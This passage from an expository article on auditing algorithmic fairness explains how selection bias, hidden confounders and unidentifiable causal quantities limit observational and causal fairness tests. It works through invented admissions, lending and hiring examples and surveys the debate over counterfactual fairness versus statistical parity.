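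They applied the method to 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods, and judged 85% of them to have selection bias. Statistical parity was the most robust of the measures they compared, and predictive parity the most fragile. In one test on census data, with up to 5% of people missing and up to 5% of outcome labels wrong, the upper bound on the violation of equalized odds reached the highest value possible. This bound is a worst case, not an estimate of the actual error, but a small measured violation is little evidence of fairness if the data are also compatible with the largest one.

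### What filtered records can still reveal

Recent work has looked for traces of selection in the data themselves. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) derives the error that arises when a hidden yes/no cause affects both the outcome and selection. If half of the people have the hidden cause, then among people with the same recorded characteristics:

True rate − rate in the records = (y0 − y1) × (s1 − s0) / [2 × (s0 + s1)]

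Here y1 and s1 are the outcome rate and the selection rate for people with the hidden cause, and y0 and s0 are the same rates for people without it. The error is zero if the hidden cause has no effect on the outcome or no effect on selection. The error in the measured gap between two groups is the difference between their errors, so selection that distorts both groups equally doesn't change the gap. The paper also finds that, under simplifying assumptions such as the even split, selection, confounding and differences between populations produce distinct patterns of covariance.

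Other researchers try to recover the causal graph. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proves that some structure in the covariances of linear Gaussian models remains after selection and carries information about both the causes and the filter. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) proposes an algorithm that looks for the direct causes and effects of a single variable when there may be both hidden variables and selection. Such methods could alert an auditor to a filter. But the graph does not reveal how many encounters ended without a stop, which the auditor needs to know in the police example.

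Selection can also distort a prediction model's measured fairness when the model itself is sound. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that the best possible model fitted to selected people is also the best for the full population if selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same inputs. Its average performance in each group can still differ between the selected people and the full population, because the selected members of a group may be easier or harder to predict than the rest. An auditor who compares error rates among selected people could therefore find a gap between groups that does not exist among the people on whom an organization will use the model, or miss one that does.

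### Causal definitions and the choice of population

Replacing statistical parity with a causal measure does not repair the data. In the police example, the total effect of race on force is the difference between two rates over all encounters, so an auditor who has only the stop records cannot compute it. If police had met 2,000 Black civilians instead of 1,000, the same stop records would mean a rate of 8% in both groups. Adjusting for seriousness within the stops does not help, because it leaves out the effect of race on who gets stopped. The immunity to Berkson's paradox that Makhlouf and colleagues attribute to causal notions therefore applies to the definitions, not to numbers computed from filtered records. Fawkes and colleagues analyzed causal fairness measures and found that flaws in the data affected those too.

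Any repair also requires deciding which population the test should describe, which Fawkes and colleagues call the *reference population*. They argue that it should include at least everyone to whom an organization applies the decision rule, and sometimes a wider group. A company's history of rejecting women may deter most of them from applying, and its hiring rates can still be equal for the men and women who do apply. The encounter rates have the same weakness. If officers approach Black civilians on weaker grounds than white ones, the people they encounter are already a selected group, and an auditor would have to start from everyone the officers could have approached.

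## Why the same data can come from a fair or an unfair process

Even if an auditor's records cover everyone in the right population, a fair process and an unfair one can produce identical records. An observational test depends only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables, so it gives both processes the same result. Unless it gives no answer, it must either miss the unfair process or wrongly flag the fair one.

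How much this matters depends on how common such pairs are. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes three levels of causal information: observational (seeing), interventional (setting) and counterfactual (what would have happened to the same individuals under a different setting). Each level determines the ones below it. But Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to determine the two higher levels, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts. The theorem concerns data without causal assumptions, so a causal graph can still determine some of the quantities that the data leave open, for example when the adjustment formula applies.

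### Two departments with the same admissions table

Suppose that a department admits 50 of 100 men and 10 of 20 women. The records contain only sex and the decision, and they are compatible with either of these invented departments:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First department: strong applicants admitted | 50 of 50 | 10 of 10 |
| First department: other applicants admitted | 0 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
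| Second department: strong applicants admitted | 50 of 50 | 10 of 16 |
| Second department: other applicants admitted | 0 of 50 | 0 of 4 |

The first department admits every strong applicant, while the second refuses six strong women and no strong men. Both admit half of each sex, so both satisfy statistical parity, and any other calculation that uses only sex and decision also gives the same result for both.

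If the records included strength, some tests would detect the difference. Equal opportunity compares admission rates among strong applicants, which are 100% for both sexes in the first department but 100% for men and 62.5% for women in the second. The second department also fails equalized odds for the same reason, as well as conditional statistical parity with strength as the stated characteristic. Predictive parity would still miss the difference, because everyone the second department admits is strong. *Calibration* is a stricter condition that requires people who received the same score or decision to have the same rate of the outcome in each group. It detects the difference among the rejected applicants, since six of the ten women are strong and none of the 50 men are.

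If the second department's own assessors had marked the six women as weak, though, its file would again be identical to the first department's.

Running more tests on the same columns does not help either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify fairness. The proof represents the difference between two groups' data as a vector, and each criterion checks that vector in one direction. A finite list leaves some directions unchecked, so if the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes the whole list violates some other criterion. The admissions example shows a separate limitation. Even a complete list could not distinguish the two departments, because it would only compare distributions and theirs are identical.

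### Two lenders with the same scores

Hardt and colleagues constructed a pair of scenarios in which the records do include the outcome. In a lending version, Y is 1 if a borrower repays and −1 if not, and A is 1 or −1 for two groups of equal size. In the first scenario, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay. The lender sees a feature X₂, such as financial activity, which equals Y plus random noise and is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds group membership to it:

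R = X₂ + A

Two people with the same financial activity therefore receive scores two points apart because they belong to different groups. Hardt and colleagues call this a kind of profiling.

In the second scenario, group is associated with wealth, X₃, and the chance of repaying depends on wealth alone. The most accurate score is R = X₃, which does not use group membership. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth in each group to match the distribution of scores in the first scenario. In both scenarios, the chance that someone with score r repays is 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), whatever their group. The joint distribution of group, score and repayment is therefore identical in the two scenarios.

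Every test that uses only these three variables must give the same result for both lenders. Both fail equalized odds, because the average score among people who repay is 2 in group 1 and 0 in group −1. If the charge is that the lender used group membership, this result is correct for the first lender but a false alarm for the second. Both lenders pass calibration, so calibration does not detect the first lender's profiling.

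Subtracting A from the score makes it satisfy equalized odds in either scenario, but this correction also means something different in each. For the first lender, it only removes the adjustment for group and leaves a score based on financial activity. The second lender would have to give different scores to equally wealthy people from different groups, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

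Even if the records had columns for A, X₂ and X₃, and an auditor found that X₃ always equals X₂ + A, both causal structures would still fit the data. Hardt and colleagues conclude that passing their test doesn't prove fairness and failing it doesn't prove unfairness. They recommend using it to find cases that need closer investigation.

They left the difference between the scenarios to intuition. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) defined it causally in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. They call a variable *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as nondiscriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if the protected attribute affects it along a path that no resolving variable blocks. If wealth is resolving, the second lender's score shows no unresolved discrimination, because group affects it only through wealth.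 The first lender's score does, even though it is the same number, because the lender computes it from group and financial activity, and group therefore affects it along a path that bypasses wealth.

Kilbertus and colleagues use this pair to prove that no observational criterion can generally determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. The same is true of the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds. The theorem holds even if everyone agrees on which variables are resolving.

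The proof relies on exact numerical coincidences. In the second scenario, for example, if two influences did not cancel exactly, the corrected score would be related to group among people who repay. Such cancellations violate *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that violations arise naturally when people design predictors, since a designer may choose the weights to cancel an influence.

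Fair and unfair processes can produce the same data even without a coincidence. If the department in the admissions example had admitted nine of the 20 women, those nine could have been the only strong women who applied, or there could have been 16 strong women, seven of whom it rejected. Statistical parity would fail in both cases, and the table would still not show which was true.

### A decision that uses sex without leaving a trace

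An example in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* goes further, because even an experiment would not expose it. Let A be sex (1 for men), D one of two departments (0 or 1) and U a fair coin toss. Most men apply to department 1 and most women to department 0. The decision is:

Ŷ = A ⊕ D ⊕ U

The symbol ⊕ means *exclusive or*, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Department 1 admits a man if the coin shows 1 and a woman if it shows 0. Department 0 does the reverse. Every combination of sex and department has an admission rate of 50%, so the process satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly. Yet changing any applicant's sex, while keeping the department and coin toss the same, would reverse the decision.

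Randomly assigning sex and department on the application forms would also produce rates of 50% throughout. The difference exists only at the counterfactual level.

Whether this process is unfair depends on what U represents. If U is luck, sex changes who gets in but not anyone's chances, and few applicants would have grounds for complaint. If U is instead 1 for people from rural schools and 0 for people from city schools, Department 1 admits all rural men and no rural women, and all city women and no city men. An auditor who recorded the type of school would see this difference, so the example is a warning about missing variables as much as about counterfactuals.

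The same paper proves that unequal admission rates are stronger evidence than equal ones, provided that nothing confounds sex, department and decision and no filter has shaped the records. If rates differ between the sexes within a department by more than chance explains, sex must directly affect the decision, and the process is unfair by each of the paper's observational, interventional and counterfactual definitions. If the rates are equal and both sexes applied to every department, setting sex while holding department fixed would not change the rates. But equal rates cannot rule out a process like the exclusive-or one, so the paper calls fairness "undecidable" in that case.

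### Choosing a test when the causal setting is known

That result already provides a reply to the impossibility argument. Two processes that produce the same data are a problem only if the auditor cannot rule one out, and an auditor who knows how the data arose may be able to do so.

In the lending example, an auditor who knew which scenario applied would know which test to use. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* derives which conditions the best possible model satisfies under different causal graphs. If groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, but the outcome affects the inputs the same way for everyone, a model that ignores group satisfies equalized odds. This matches the first scenario, with financial activity as the input, so a violation of equalized odds there would suggest that the lender used group. If groups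 differ in their inputs, but the inputs lead to the outcome the same way for everyone, the best model satisfies calibration and generally violates equalized odds. This matches the second scenario, so a violation of equalized odds there is not evidence against the lender.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove a closer correspondence. They ask when an observational test is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, which requires each person to receive the same prediction as they would with a different protected attribute. The answer depends on how the data became biased:

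| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent test |
|---|---|---|
| Error in measuring the outcome | Race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted, but not whether someone commits it | Statistical parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Disease and social status both affect who has laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the inputs | Financial history and the protected attribute both affect who uses a bank | Calibration |

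A counterfactually fair predictor can use only the part of the inputs that the protected attribute does not affect. With measurement error, no open path connects that part to the attribute, so predictions are independent of the attribute. With selection on the outcome, being in the data is a collider (attribute → selection ← outcome), which links the attribute to the outcome and, through it, to the predictor's inputs. Holding the outcome fixed breaks this link, so predictions are independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome, which is equalized odds. With selection on the inputs, the link between attribute and outcome runs through the inputs that the predictor uses, so it disappears among people with the same prediction, which is calibration.

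The second row applies to the admissions example if barriers deter weaker women, but not weaker men, from applying. The applicants are then selected on sex and strength together, and the right test is equalized odds, which the first department passes and the second fails.

Anthis and Veitch illustrated the result with census data on income, to which they added an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. For every person, they averaged the predictions that a model made with the attribute set to each value, which gives a counterfactually fair predictor under their assumptions. The gaps between groups, in percentage points and ignoring their direction, were:

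| Source of bias | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the outcome | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the inputs | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

The gap was close to zero on the matching test and much larger on the others, so an auditor who chose the wrong test would have wrongly flagged a counterfactually fair predictor as unfair. The experiment does not show whether an unfair predictor could also pass the matching test.

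The equivalence needs three conditions. First, nothing may confound the protected attribute with the inputs or the outcome. Second, the association between the attribute and the outcome must be "purely spurious", which means that neither may affect the other and that, among people in the same group, only inputs the attribute does not affect may carry information about the outcome. The second condition excludes the lender who relies on wealth, and any case in which sex affects experience and experience affects performance at work. The third condition is faithfulness.

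### The dispute over statistical parity

Faithfulness also matters to the argument over whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to statistical parity. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the notion, identified conditions under which a counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies statistical parity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claimed that the two are essentially equivalent, because any algorithm that satisfies parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification.

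Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, refutes this with a predictor that scores people by their position within their own group:

Ŷ = (X − average of X in the person's group) / standard deviation of X in that group

If X is normally distributed in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both, so parity holds. Counterfactual fairness also requires that a woman who scores 1, because she is one standard deviation above the average for women, would score 1 as a man. Whether she would depends on the correlation between the value of X that a person would have as a woman and the value they would have as a man. If the correlation is 0.5, her expected score as a man is only 0.5. Nobody is observed as both, so no one can learn the correlation from records or experiments.

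Silva grants that parity can imply counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, such as a single error term that stays the same whichever group a person belongs to. The counterexample is also compatible with Anthis and Veitch's theorem, because its predictor uses group membership to cancel the influence of group on X, which the theorem's faithfulness assumption rules out. But companies that adjust a model until it passes a parity test may create this kind of cancellation. The theorem is therefore least reliable for models tuned to pass, although Anthis and Veitch propose using such tuning to achieve counterfactual fairness.

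Later work has obtained other correspondences by changing the assumptions. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) consider a hypothetical world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. A predictor trained on data from that world satisfies statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, so there is no need to choose among them. They estimate the data from that world, which requires a causal graph of the actual world. They justify its equal outcome rates by presuming that the observed differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

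In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) reach a different equivalence in a model of student grades. Ability and gender both affect coursework, coursework affects later grades, and ability has the same distribution for each gender. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to equal distributions of predictions among students of the same ability, which is conditional statistical parity with ability as the stated characteristic. Under their definition, changing a student's gender also redraws the random influences on coursework, so the comparison is between distributions of predictions and avoids the unknown correlation in Silva's example. Ability is not in the records, so they assume a known formula that recovers it exactly from coursework and gender. Two auditors with different formulas could therefore reach opposite conclusions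 about the same predictions.

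## Causal measures of discrimination and their limits

Counterfactual fairness is one of many causal notions. Makhlouf and colleagues examine nineteen in their survey, and these differ mainly in which influences of the protected attribute they count. To see the differences, suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply to an employer, and that more of the women have degrees. (The numbers are invented.)

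| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 36 of 60 hired (60%) | 28 of 40 hired (70%) |
| Without a degree | 4 of 40 hired (10%) | 12 of 60 hired (20%) |
| All | 40 of 100 hired (40%) | 40 of 100 hired (40%) |

The employer satisfies statistical parity only because the women are better educated. At each level of education, it hires women 10 percentage points less often than men. Assume for now that the records have not been filtered and that no hidden variable affects any two of sex, education and hiring.

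### The main definitions

Let A be 0 for women and 1 for men, and let the mediator M be 1 for people with a degree. Ŷ(a) is the decision a person would receive if an intervention set A to a, and M(a) is the education they would then have. Researchers disagree about whether sex or race can be a cause in this sense, but the definitions require that they can. Each effect below compares being a woman with being a man, so a negative number is a disadvantage for women.

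The *total effect* is the difference between the hiring rate if everyone were a woman and the rate if everyone were a man, with education free to change as a result:

TE = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1))

Nothing confounds sex with hiring here, so the total effect equals the recorded gap, which is zero.

The *controlled direct effect* also sets the mediator to the same value m for everyone:

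CDE(m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0, M = m)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1, M = m))

It is −10 points with a degree and −10 points without one.

The *natural direct effect* changes sex but leaves each person with the education they would have had as a man:

NDE = P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1)

Without confounding, this is the average penalty weighted by men's education, or 0.4 × (60 − 70) + 0.6 × (10 − 20) = −10 points.

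The *natural indirect effect* does the reverse. The employer treats everyone as a man, but they have the education they would have had as women:

NIE = P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1)

Again assuming no confounding, the indirect effect is 70 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 20 × (0.4 − 0.6) = +10 points, which cancels the direct penalty.

A natural direct effect of zero can hide discrimination. If the employer instead hired 55% of the women with degrees and 30% of those without, the controlled direct effects would be −15 and +10 points, but the natural direct effect would be 0.4 × (−15) + 0.6 × 10 = 0. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* warns of the same cancellation between a department that favours men and one that favours women.

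*Path-specific effects* let an auditor choose which routes count. For a set of paths π:

PSE(π) = P(Ŷ = 1 with A set to 0 along π and to 1 along all other paths) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1)

In an example from Makhlouf and colleagues, sex affects hiring directly and also through education and hobbies. An employer might justify the path through education but not the path through hobbies, which mainly indicate an applicant's sex. The set π would then contain the direct path and the path through hobbies.

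*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues defined in *Counterfactual Fairness*, applies to individuals. For anyone with the record X = x and attribute a, and for any other value a′:

P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) for every decision y

Counterfactual fairness requires that, given everything on file about a person, each possible decision is as likely as it would have been if their protected attribute had been different and everything it influences had changed accordingly. Checking this means inferring the person's unrecorded background factors from their record (*abduction*), changing the attribute (*action*), and recalculating everything that depends on it (*prediction*).

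Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Suppose a driver's preference for red cars is X = A + U, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. A member with X = 3 must have U = 2, and would have had X = 2 outside the group. A premium based on X would therefore change with group membership, while one based on X − A would not. An insurer that ignores A cannot calculate X − A, so ignoring the protected attribute can make a decision less fair by this definition.

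*No proxy discrimination*, from Kilbertus and colleagues, replaces the protected attribute with a proxy Q, such as a name or a language spoken at home:

P(Ŷ = y | do(Q = q)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(Q = q′)) for all values q and q′

Kilbertus and colleagues prefer proxies because it is easier to say what changing a name would involve than what changing someone's race would. In their linear example, a feature X equals αA + βQ + noise, where A is the protected attribute and Q is the proxy, and the score is λX + κQ. Raising Q by one unit changes the score by λβ + κ, so a designer can remove the proxy's influence by choosing κ = −λβ. This definition still permits the attribute to affect the score through αA.

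Judea Pearl's three levels of causal information separate these measures by how much an auditor must know to compute them:

| Measure | Result for the employer | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Gap of 0 | Observation |
| Total effect | 0 | Intervention |
| Controlled direct effect | −10 points at each level of education | Intervention |
| No proxy discrimination | Violated if the employer infers sex from names | Intervention |
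| Natural direct effect | −10 points | Counterfactual |
| Natural indirect effect | +10 points | Counterfactual |
| Path-specific effect, direct path only | −10 points | Counterfactual |
| Counterfactual fairness | Violated | Counterfactual |

An experiment that could set A and M would measure any intervention-level quantity. Counterfactual quantities combine two settings for the same person, such as being treated as a woman while having the education that person would have had as a man.

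The last row follows from the numbers in the hiring table. The employer hires 60% of the women with degrees. Since 60% of women but only 40% of men have degrees, at most two thirds of these women would have had one as men, and the employer would have hired at most 53% of them. The exact figure depends on how many would not have had degrees, which no record contains.

### Splitting the parity gap into three parts

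If the protected attribute has a common cause with the decision, the parity gap also contains a part that is not an effect of the attribute at all. Zhang and Bareinboim showed in 2018 how to separate it from the others. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use their result, which changes one thing at a time on the way from the men's hiring rate to the women's:

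| Step | Rate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men as they are | P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 1) | 40% |
| The same men, treated as women but with their own education | P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1 given A = 1) | 30% |
| The same men, with the education they would have had as women | P(Ŷ(0) = 1 given A = 1) | 40% |
| Women as they are | P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 0) | 40% |

The change from each row to the next is the direct part, the indirect part and the spurious part, in that order. They always add up to the parity gap because the two middle rates cancel:

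Parity gap = direct + indirect + spurious = −10 + 10 + 0 = 0

(Plečko and Bareinboim put minus signs before the last two parts because they measure those changes in the opposite direction.)

The spurious part is zero here because nothing confounds sex, but it is large in the teacher-firing example. The system fires 5.8% of teachers with strong classes and 5.8% of teachers with weak ones. Makhlouf and colleagues calculate that it would have fired 20.2% of the teachers with strong classes if they had been given weak ones. The direct part is therefore +14.4 points and the spurious part is −14.4 points.

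Without confounding, the direct part equals the rate term from the earlier arithmetic and the indirect part equals the composition term, apart from their signs. An auditor can call them effects only because of the causal graph.

Plečko and Bareinboim say that a system satisfies *causal statistical parity* when all three parts are zero. Neither the employer nor the firing system meets this condition. Plečko and Bareinboim relax it for routes that the law would accept as a business necessity.

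### What the records can determine

A causal quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model with the same graph and recorded frequencies. The total effect of sex on the employer's hiring is identifiable because nothing confounds the two.

The direct effect is identifiable only if nothing hidden affects both education and hiring. Suppose that the employer actually ignores sex and education and judges only ability, which it assesses at interview and does not record:

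| Ability | Applicants of each sex | Who has a degree | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | Everyone | 70% |
| Middling | 20 | Women only | 40% |
| Weak | 40 | No one | 10% |

Of the 60 women with degrees, 40 are strong and 20 are middling, so the employer hires 28 + 8 = 36 of them. All 40 men with degrees are strong, and it hires 28 of them. The other entries also match the original table. The direct effect of sex is now zero, but women's hiring rate is still 10 points lower than that of men with the same education. Education is a collider on the path sex → education ← ability → hiring, so comparing people with the same education links sex to ability. Statistical parity therefore correctly indicates that this employer does not discriminate, while the within-education comparison wrongly suggests that it does.

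The total effect can also be unidentifiable if a hidden variable affects both the protected attribute and the decision. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one ethnic group and 40% of another. It might prefer the first group, or it might approve all applicants from wealthy families and no one else, and these applicants might make up 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. If the records omit family wealth, the total effect could be 20 percentage points or zero.

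Some path-specific effects are not identifiable even when every common cause is recorded. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college where race affects applicants' educational opportunities. Better opportunities raise test scores both through better preparation, which the college may consider fair, and through access to test coaching, which it may not. Isolating the effect through coaching would require each applicant's opportunities to take one value for coaching and another for preparation. Makhlouf and colleagues explain that the records cannot determine a path-specific effect when a variable lies on both a path being measured and one being excluded, as opportunities do here.

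When a quantity is not identifiable, an auditor can still calculate bounds. Of the 100 women who applied to the employer, 36 have degrees and got the job, 24 have degrees and did not, and 40 have no degree. If all the women had degrees, the employer would therefore hire between 36% and 76% of them. For men the range is 28% to 88%. The controlled direct effect of sex for people with degrees must lie between 36 − 88 = −52 points and 76 − 28 = +48 points. In general:

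Lowest value: P(Ŷ = 1, M = m | A = 0) + P(Ŷ = 0, M = m | A = 1) − 1

Highest value: 1 − P(Ŷ = 0, M = m | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1, M = m | A = 1)

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* derives these bounds for each department, allowing for a hidden cause of both department choice and admission. It also proves that tests for three definitions of a direct effect (an arrow in the graph, an interventional difference and a counterfactual one) all amount to checking whether zero lies within the bounds for every department. If zero falls outside the bounds for any department, sex has a direct effect; otherwise, a direct effect can be neither established nor ruled out.

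This check is weak when there are many departments. The bounds can exclude zero only if the department's share of the women and its share of the men add up to more than 100%. At a university with dozens of departments, hardly any distribution of applicants would meet that condition.

*Sensitivity analysis* is often more informative because it measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Among people with degrees, the gap that a hidden ability could produce equals the difference between the sexes in the share of strong applicants, multiplied by how much being strong raises the chance of being hired. For the employer that judges only ability, the shares differ by 33 points and being strong adds 30 points, which gives the full 10-point gap. An auditor who knows that ability differs much less than this between male and female graduates can conclude that some of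 the penalty is real. Rosenblatt and Witter mention a 2020 paper by Kilbertus and colleagues that does a similar analysis for counterfactual fairness by allowing the unrecorded influences on different variables to be correlated.

### Are causal measures immune to Simpson's paradox?

The claim of immunity is correct for the total effect when the third variable is a confounder, as in the teacher-firing example. When the third variable is a mediator, the total effect equals the parity gap, so it misses the employer's direct penalty just as statistical parity does.

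An example in the survey by Makhlouf and colleagues appears to contradict this. Twelve women and twelve men apply for jobs, and the employer hires five of each. Most of the women apply for jobs with flexible hours, which are harder to get. For those jobs, the employer hires a quarter of the applicants of each sex. For the other jobs, it hires three quarters of the women and half of the men. The example includes an invented outcome for each applicant as a member of the opposite sex, and the total effect calculated from these outcomes is 12.5 points in favour of women.

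But in the invented outcomes, the employer would have hired seven of the twelve men if they had been women, compared with five of the twelve actual women. If nothing confounds sex with hiring, only chance can make those two numbers differ, and the survey's formula for that situation gives a total effect of zero in a large population. The bias is detectable in the example only because the hypothetical outcomes imply some further difference between the men and women who applied.

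Counterfactual fairness fails in the opposite direction at Berkeley, where it implies statistical parity and so raises the same false alarm. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves this implication. If the process is counterfactually fair, the women who applied to each department would have been admitted at the same rate had they been men. Averaged over departments, women's overall admission rate therefore equals the rate they would have had as men. Because nothing confounds sex, that is also the men's actual rate, so statistical parity holds. The proof still works if a hidden cause, such as technical skill, affects both department choice and admission.

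Kusner and colleagues anticipated this problem. An appendix to their paper contains a path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness, which keeps the applicant's actual department d:

P(Ŷ(a′, d) = 1 | D = d, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a, d) = 1 | D = d, A = a)

This version does not raise the false alarm. If there are no hidden causes, we can test it by comparing admission rates within departments, which is conditional statistical parity. But if a hidden cause affects both department choice and admission, that comparison is no longer valid, and we have to use the check on the bounds instead.

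A causal measure avoids Simpson's paradox only if it captures the causal paths at issue in the discrimination claim and the causal graph is correct. An observational test can do equally well under the same conditions, because an identifiable causal quantity can, by definition, be computed by a formula from the recorded frequencies. Causal reasoning helps an auditor choose that formula and recognize when none exists.

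### Counterfactual fairness and statistical parity again

The Berkeley result gives some support to Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that counterfactual fairness is "basically" statistical parity, but only in one direction. Their argument for the other direction, from parity to counterfactual fairness, starts with any predictor that satisfies parity and treats its output as an estimate of the person's hidden background factors. A new predictor repeats that estimate. Changing the protected attribute does not change the estimate, so the new predictor counts as counterfactually fair.

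Silva objects that this confuses a mathematical construction with a cause. Calling a number a background factor does not make it one, and the proof does not show that the person's output would have been the same if they had belonged to another group.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is already specified. But they start with only a predictor and can choose any causal model that fits it. An auditor can't choose the model, because the employer's records came from one actual process. The original employer in this section satisfies parity but violates counterfactual fairness, so Silva is right for auditing purposes.

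Counterfactual fairness also does not always imply parity. Silva notes that a predictor may use variables that are associated with the protected attribute but not affected by it. For example, if a lender considers the wealth of an applicant's parents, changing the applicant's own race in the causal model does not change that wealth. The lender can therefore pass the counterfactual test while approving racial groups at very different rates.

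Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness with three simple benchmarks, using data on law students, health and loans. Two of the benchmarks, which adjust predictions until they satisfy parity, did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva replies that a poor result may only mean that the causal model behind an algorithm was wrong. He also points out that one of the three algorithms just omits the protected attributes, which is the approach the red-car example is used to argue against.

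Despite the dispute, some work still treats the two notions as the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites Rosenblatt and Witter's theorems as proof that they are equivalent, and criticizes counterfactual fairness on that basis.

### When the applicants are already a selected group

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, question *ignorability*, an assumption behind most counterfactuals that researchers calculate from data. For sex, ignorability means that if the men in the data had been born female, they would look, as a group, like the women in the data. The usual models imply this because they assume that the protected attribute shares no causes with the other variables and that the unrecorded influences are independent of one another. Random assignment makes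 ignorability true in a medical trial. Fawkes and colleagues accept it as roughly true of sex in a whole population, but not of race, which children inherit along with their families' circumstances.

Even for sex, ignorability usually fails once selection has affected who is in the data. Fawkes and colleagues use law school applicants as their main example. If society discourages women from studying law, some of the men who applied would not have done so as women, and the women who did apply are unusual. Being in the data is a collider, since both sex and grades affect who applies. Fawkes and colleagues show that ignorability holds only if there was no selection, the selection was effectively random, or its influences balance exactly.

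The exact balance is a condition on each person's chance of being in the data. A woman's chance, divided by the average woman's, must equal the chance she would have had as a man, divided by the average man's. *Adult*, a widely used dataset about income, fails this condition. Its compilers took census records and kept everyone who met a few thresholds, such as earning more than $100 a year. Fawkes and colleagues estimate that the average woman's chance of inclusion was 0.475 times the average man's. A woman who met the thresholds was certain to be included, so for the condition to hold, her chance as a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 210%, which is impossible. No model of the usual kind can therefore produce the right counterfactuals for this dataset.

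A predictor that is counterfactually fair according to such a model still satisfies statistical parity in the data, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that it has no further causal meaning. This could reconcile the two sides of the parity dispute, because the definitions differ but methods that apply counterfactual fairness to filtered data may deliver only parity. Path-specific effects rely on the same assumption, so the experiments that Nabi and Shpitser ran on the *Adult* data also lose their guarantee.

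Silva agrees with Fawkes and colleagues that selection bias matters, and thinks their paper could have gone further, but he regards selection bias as a difficulty for all causal modelling. He disputes their example of a law school applicant who earned good grades despite a disability that halves the time available for study. They argue that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this exceptional person as an average applicant without the disability.

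Silva answers that the predictor can use both the score a person would earn with the disability and the score they would earn without it. Suppose two applicants score 70, only one has the disability, and it lowers anyone's score by 15 points. The disabled applicant would have scored 85 without it, and the other would have scored 55 with it. A predictor that averages each applicant's two scores gives them 77.5 and 62.5, so the disabled applicant gets credit for scoring 70 despite the disability.

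This reply works if the 15-point figure is known. But if only exceptional disabled students apply to law school, their average score may be close to everyone else's, and a model fitted to applicants would estimate that the disability has little effect. The predictor would then rank the two applicants almost equally, which is the result Fawkes and colleagues feared. Estimating the true effect requires data on people who did not apply.

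### Using causal definitions as decision rules

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when the true causal model is known. They prove that if a college must satisfy a causal definition of fairness when choosing whom to admit, its policy is almost always *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that there is another policy that everyone with preferences in a broad class would favour. In their main example, the class contains everyone who views both academic preparation and diversity positively or neutrally. "Almost always" means that the exceptions form a negligible set among all possible populations of applicants. The theorem does not show that every racial group fares worse.

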